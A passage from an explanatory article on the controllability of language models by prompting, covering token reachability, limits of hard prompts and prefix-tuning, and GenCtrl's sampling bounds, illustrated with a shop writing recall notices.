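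The theorem requires more than a finite probability, although the paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour that has one. If a model added an emoji to 1% of its sentences at random, whatever came before, emojis would have a nonzero probability, yet no prompt could make them more common. The proof wouldn't apply to this model because no fixed α works. A writer who used an emoji in every sentence could have a weight of at most 0.01 in texts of one sentence, 0.0001 in texts of two, and so on towards zero. Real models respond to context, so this case is extreme, but it shows that the mixture is a substantial assumption. Wolf and colleagues leave it to later work to establish how far real models can be split this way.

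The theorem is also about general tendencies, so it can guarantee the shop a chattier model, but not a chatty notice with the right return address.

### Steering a single token

Before control theorists design a controller for a system, they usually ask which states the system can reach. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied this question to language models by treating the prompt as a control input. They keep a text x₀ fixed, put a prompt in front of it, and let the model pick the most likely next token. A token y is reachable if some prompt of at most k tokens makes the model pick y.

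Their measure of control applies to a collection of pairs, each with a fixed text and a target token. A model is k-ε controllable on that collection if

P(y is not reachable from x₀ with at most k prompt tokens) ≤ ε

With k = 10 and ε = 0.03, for example, prompts of up to ten tokens can produce the target in at least 97% of the pairs.

The researchers used automated searches to look for prompts for Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, with fixed texts from Wikipedia.

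| Target token | Reached with at most ten prompt tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next | At least 97% | All three |
| One of the 75 tokens the model thought likeliest | At least 85% | All three |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% | Falcon-7b |

The first target is fairly easy, since the models would presumably have predicted many of the real tokens without help. The result for the last target is more surprising, because some of the tokens the model ranked least likely became its top prediction after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens the search reached, those with a low starting rank did not necessarily need a longer prompt. A low probability before prompting is therefore weak evidence that an output is out of reach.

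These percentages are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that works. The prompts did not have to make sense to a reader. The targets were single tokens, while a recall notice has dozens, and Bhargava and colleagues leave longer outputs to future work.

They also proved a limit in the other direction, for one part of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. In self-attention, each token's internal vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The output of a self-attention layer therefore has one part that comes from the fixed text and another that comes from the prompt. To produce a target vector, the prompt has to cancel whatever the fixed text contributes at right angles to that target. The target is unreachable if

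size of the fixed text's contribution at right angles > k × γ

Here γ (unrelated to the score above) limits how much of the unwanted contribution one prompt token can cancel. It depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest size allowed for the prompt's vectors. If the unwanted contribution has size 3 and each token can cancel at most 0.5, no prompt of five tokens can reach the target. With six tokens the theorem no longer rules it out, but it doesn't show that a suitable prompt exists. The theorem also covers only a single layer, so a shop can't use it to determine which notices a whole model is unable to write.

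### Prompts that are too short or too long

Counting the possible prompts and outputs gives a limit for whole models. If a model always picks its most likely token, each prompt leads to one output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, prompts of k tokens can produce at most Vᵏ outputs, but there are Vⁿ possible texts of n tokens, so k-token prompts can't reach most texts longer than k tokens. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, tried all 32,000 single-token prompts on LLaMA-7B and got only 24,426 different completions, because some prompts led to the same text.

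This limit matters less than it seems, because nearly all possible texts are gibberish. The shop could also paste the exact notice into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, but if it already had the notice, it would not need the model.

A harder problem is to find one prompt that works for many requests, such as a standing instruction for every product the shop sells. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits for this case. A "hard" prompt consists of ordinary tokens, while a "soft" prompt consists of numerical vectors that need not match any word. For some sets of queries, no transformer can accurately produce every possible set of answers with hard prompts whose length grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the answers.

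The prompt's length relative to the query and answer also matters. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt has little effect on the later part of the answer, so its average effect per token shrinks towards zero. If the prompt is much longer than the query and answer together, the model gives almost the same answer to any two queries that have the same length and end with the same token, such as "Is the K2 recalled?" and "Is the T4 recalled?" A prompt whose length stays in proportion to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

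Yu and colleagues advise users to keep prompt length in proportion to answer length. This advice goes further than their proofs support, because these limits apply only beyond some length that depends on the model. The theorems don't show whether a 2,000-token system prompt is too long for a particular chatbot.

### Finding a prompt that exists

The same study shows why a search may fail even when a good prompt exists. Deciding whether any prompt within a length limit brings a model's error below a chosen level is NP-complete. This means a proposed prompt can be checked quickly by running the model, but a fast method of finding such a prompt in every case would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast method. Finding the best prompt is at least as hard.

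The proof starts with a logic puzzle in which many variables must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Yu and colleagues construct a transformer that gives the right answer only if its prompt spells out a solution to the puzzle. Any program that could quickly find good prompts for every transformer could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. The result holds even for a single query with a single correct answer.

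The result applies to the worst case, and its proof uses a transformer built only to encode a puzzle. An ordinary model asked for a formal notice usually produces one on the first attempt. Still, the result means that nobody should expect a prompt-optimisation program that is fast and always finds the best prompt.

A search can also find a prompt that works on its test examples but fails on new ones. Yu and colleagues prove that ruling this out for all prompts of a given length requires the number of examples to grow in proportion to that length. For prompts of up to 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, their bound requires about 449,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every prompt's success rate on the examples is within 10 percentage points of its true rate.

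The number is so large because the guarantee covers every prompt that a search might pick. If the shop finishes its prompt first and then tests it on requests that weren't used to write it, about 185 examples are enough for the same accuracy, according to a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality).

### Reachable and controllable sets

A shop cares more about whether the prompts it might actually write would work than about whether some strange string of tokens would. GenCtrl, a toolkit from Cheng and colleagues, tests realistic prompts by sampling conversations. Each conversation has a starting point x₀, such as an opening message. The user then sends one or more inputs, and after t turns a program measures the model's output, for example by scoring its formality from 0 to 1.

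The reachable set of a starting point x₀ contains every value that some allowed sequence of inputs can produce from it. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every starting point. Since one odd starting point could empty that set, the researchers also define an α-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting points. With four possible starting points and an α of 0.25, a value must be reachable from at least three of them. This α is a tolerance, unlike Wolf and colleagues' α, which was the weight of a behaviour.

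A model can only produce a countable number of texts, so it may never hit a formality of exactly 0.333. The researchers therefore allow a margin of error and divide the scale into bins. With a margin of 0.1, formality has ten. The algorithm then

1. draws a starting point at random;
2. draws random inputs, runs the conversation and records the measured value, repeating this m times to estimate the reachable set;
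3. does the same for k starting points in total;
4. keeps only the values that appear in all k estimated sets.

### How many samples are enough?

The first theorem gives the number of samples for each starting point. Suppose random inputs land in a certain bin with probability p. The chance that m samples all miss it is (1 − p)ᵐ, so with N such bins, the chance of missing at least one is no more than N × (1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below an allowed error δ_R, m must be at least N and satisfy

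m ≥ log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p)

For ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001, the right-hand side is 179.6, so each starting point needs 180 samples.

The second theorem gives the number of starting points. If a value is reachable from fewer than 90% of them, the chance that it appears in all k reachable sets is below 0.9ᵏ, provided the sets themselves are accurate. The theorem requires

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

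Here ε limits the total weight of values the estimate wrongly includes, and δ_C is the allowed chance of exceeding that limit because of an unlucky choice of starting points. With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ_C at 0.05, the result is 56.9, so the test needs 57 starting points and 57 × 180 = 10,260 samples in total.

All 57 reachable sets have to be accurate at once, so their errors accumulate:

overall confidence = (1 − δ_C) × (1 − δ_R)ᵏ = 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷ ≈ 0.90

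Allowing an error of 0.05 for each set would cut the samples per starting point from 180 to 104, but the overall confidence would be only 0.95 × 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%. The estimate might still be right, but the theorem would provide almost no guarantee of that.

The guarantee is also much more useful for confirming control than for ruling it out. Cheng and colleagues state that their estimate never omits a value that belongs in the α-controllable set, but this is true only when α is zero. When α is 0.1, a value reachable from 95% of starting points belongs in the set. But with 57 random starting points, the estimate would include that value only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁷), because a single failure removes it. When this test finds that a model is "not fully controllable", the cause may be a few starting points from which some values can't be reached.

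The sampling test also tends to miss values that few prompts produce. Suppose that, from every starting point, one random prompt in a hundred produces a very casual notice. By the strict definition, the casual notice is controllable, since a suitable prompt always exists. For any one starting point, the chance that it appears at least once in 180 samples is about 84%, but the chance that it appears for all 57 starting points is less than one in 10,000. A search like the one in *What's the Magic Word?* might well find the prompt, while the sampling test would count the value as unreachable. The two studies measure different things, and the sampling test is closer to what someone writing ordinary prompts would encounter.

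### Formality with and without examples

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models to write a "story", usually a single sentence, with a formality between 0% and 100%. The first request contained either no examples or five, with formality levels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A separate program scored the formality of the result. If the score was off, they told the model the requested and measured levels and asked it to try again.

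Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, and all of them tended to write too formally. With five examples and five turns, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole formality scale, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Five examples in a single turn helped Qwen and Gemma more than five turns of feedback without examples, while the opposite was true for SmolLM3.

Qwen often succeeded by adapting the nearest example. The example for 25% formality was "Wow I'm so tired". Asked for 25.65%, Qwen wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. When told this was too informal, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. Qwen may therefore need examples spread along the scale to reach all of it. A prompt with only formal examples might produce a narrower range.

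Feedback often made models overshoot the target instead of settling on it. In other cases it changed very little. In one such case, Qwen was asked for a formality score of 96.31%, and its first answer scored 99.72%. After being told that this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", then replaced "at once" with "immediately" and "without delay", and finally returned to "at once". Every version scored above 99.6%. These answers still count as reaching the target, because the test allows a margin of 10 points.

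Larger Qwen models, up to 14 billion parameters, reached more of the scale without examples, but their calibration (how closely the output follows the request) stopped improving much earlier. At 14 billion parameters, the average error was still about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. Random levels of formality would give an average error of 0.33, and always writing text with a formality of 0.5 would give 0.25. The 14-billion-parameter model's output rose and fell with the requested level, but on average it was no closer to the target than that constant answer would be. Qwen3-4B did much better with five examples and five turns, with a median error of 0.09.

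Success on one task did not predict success on another. With five examples, Gemma3-4B reached 61% of the requested range for average word length, compared with 18% for SmolLM3 and 7% for Qwen3-4B, which sometimes produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". But Qwen was perfectly controllable when asked for an even or an odd number, and Gemma was not. SmolLM3 usually gave the right kind of number but failed the test because its results depended on how the conversation had begun.

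The difference between being able to produce a value and producing it on request was clearest in image generators. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* gives colour saturation as the starkest example. FLUX-s and SDXL produced images at every level of saturation, so they passed the test for controllability. However, the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so asking for a particular level hardly helped a user get it.

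### What the guarantee leaves out

GenCtrl's guarantee applies only to the prompts, starting points and measure that the tester chose. A different way of asking for formality could change the result, as the five examples did. The openings in the formality test were unrelated to the task, so the results don't show what would happen after a long argument about casual writing. The formality score also doesn't measure whether the text is useful.

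The largest language model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and the fuller comparisons used models of 3 or 4 billion. Frontier models may be much easier to control. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so a company could run the same test on a commercial model if it paid for more than 10,000 conversations.

Testing several attributes at once takes far more samples. Four attributes with ten bins each have 10,000 combinations, and random prompts would hit each one less often, so the threshold p would have to fall. If it falls in proportion, from 0.05 to 0.00005, the first theorem requires about 322,000 samples for each starting point, or more than 18 million for 57 starting points. Cheng and colleagues point out that attributes usually vary together, which leaves fewer combinations to cover, but they acknowledge that the method scales badly. They suggest broader categories,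 such as "safe" and "unsafe". Measuring steering error, as Chang and colleagues did for four attributes, takes far fewer samples but doesn't guarantee which outputs are reachable.

### What training can do that a prompt may not

If no prompt produces the right output, a developer can change the model's weights instead. Petrov and colleagues compared the two approaches by studying prefix-tuning, in which a developer leaves the weights alone and trains vectors to put before the text at every layer. Every ordinary prompt corresponds to some prefix, so prompts can't do anything that prefixes can't.

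Within an attention layer, a prefix can take attention away from the text but can't change how the rest is divided. If it takes a share s, then

new attention to a token = (1 − s) × old attention to that token

Suppose a layer gives "kettle" 60% of its attention, "recall" 30% and "the" 10%. A prefix that takes half the attention leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%, so "kettle" still gets twice as much as "recall". The layer's output becomes a blend of its original output and a contribution from the prefix. Changing the model's weights can also change the ratios between the words' shares.

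This strict limit applies when the text enters the layer unchanged, as it does at the first layer. Later layers receive vectors that the prefix has altered, so their attention can shift. The researchers show that these shifts remain more restricted than those training can make.

They tested the consequences on very small transformers that worked with lists of numbers. One had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order. Training all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but using a prefix instead gave 0% accuracy. Another model had learned four tasks and, without being told which to do, chose each about a quarter of the time. Prefixes selected the desired task with 90% to 98% accuracy. A prefix could also combine two familiar skills, sorting a list and then adding one to each number, with 93% accuracy.

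Prefix-tuning scored at most 1% on a task that required the model to learn a new skill, replacing each number in a list with a count of how often it appeared there. LoRA, which trains a small set of additions to the weights, reached 92% with as many trainable values as a prefix that scored 0%, so prefix-tuning did not fail for lack of trainable values.

The experiments suggest that prompts can select and combine skills a model already has but may be unable to add new ones. It is unclear how often this limit matters in large models, which learn a vast range of skills in pretraining. Writing a formal recall notice in three sentences, for example, combines several common skills. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems. An earlier version of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* described prefix-tuning as "strictly less expressive" than training all the weights,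 but the revised abstract changed "strictly" to "potentially".

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating a trained model as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data. A prompt gives the model evidence about which task to perform. The right prompt is enough to produce the best possible predictions for some target tasks, but others require changing the model's weights.

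*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefix-tuning changed attention patterns considerably in real language models and still performed badly. This suggests that something other than the attention limit caused the poor results. The finding is consistent with the proof, under which a prefix can still take attention from the text and alter later layers.

Other researchers have proved that soft prompts, which consist of vectors, can make a suitable model compute a wide range of functions. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reviews a proof that changing only the prefix can make a transformer with the right fixed weights approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another. Hsu and Lai's *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) shows that even a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad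 class of smooth functions when it has a suitable soft prompt.

In this construction, each vector in the prompt stores an example of the function's input and output. When a new input arrives, attention gives the most weight to the stored examples nearest to it and averages their outputs. The model looks up answers stored in the prompt, so it does not need a new way of dividing its attention over the input. The result is therefore compatible with the failures in the sorting test.

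Controlling a model this way also takes many vectors. For a function that varies in ten independent directions, halving the error bound takes about 64 times as many, even under favourable assumptions. Someone typing a prompt can't supply these vectors, because most of them don't correspond to any word. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction when they reconcile the limits they report with the proofs of universality, which rely on soft prompts or on transformers built for the purpose.
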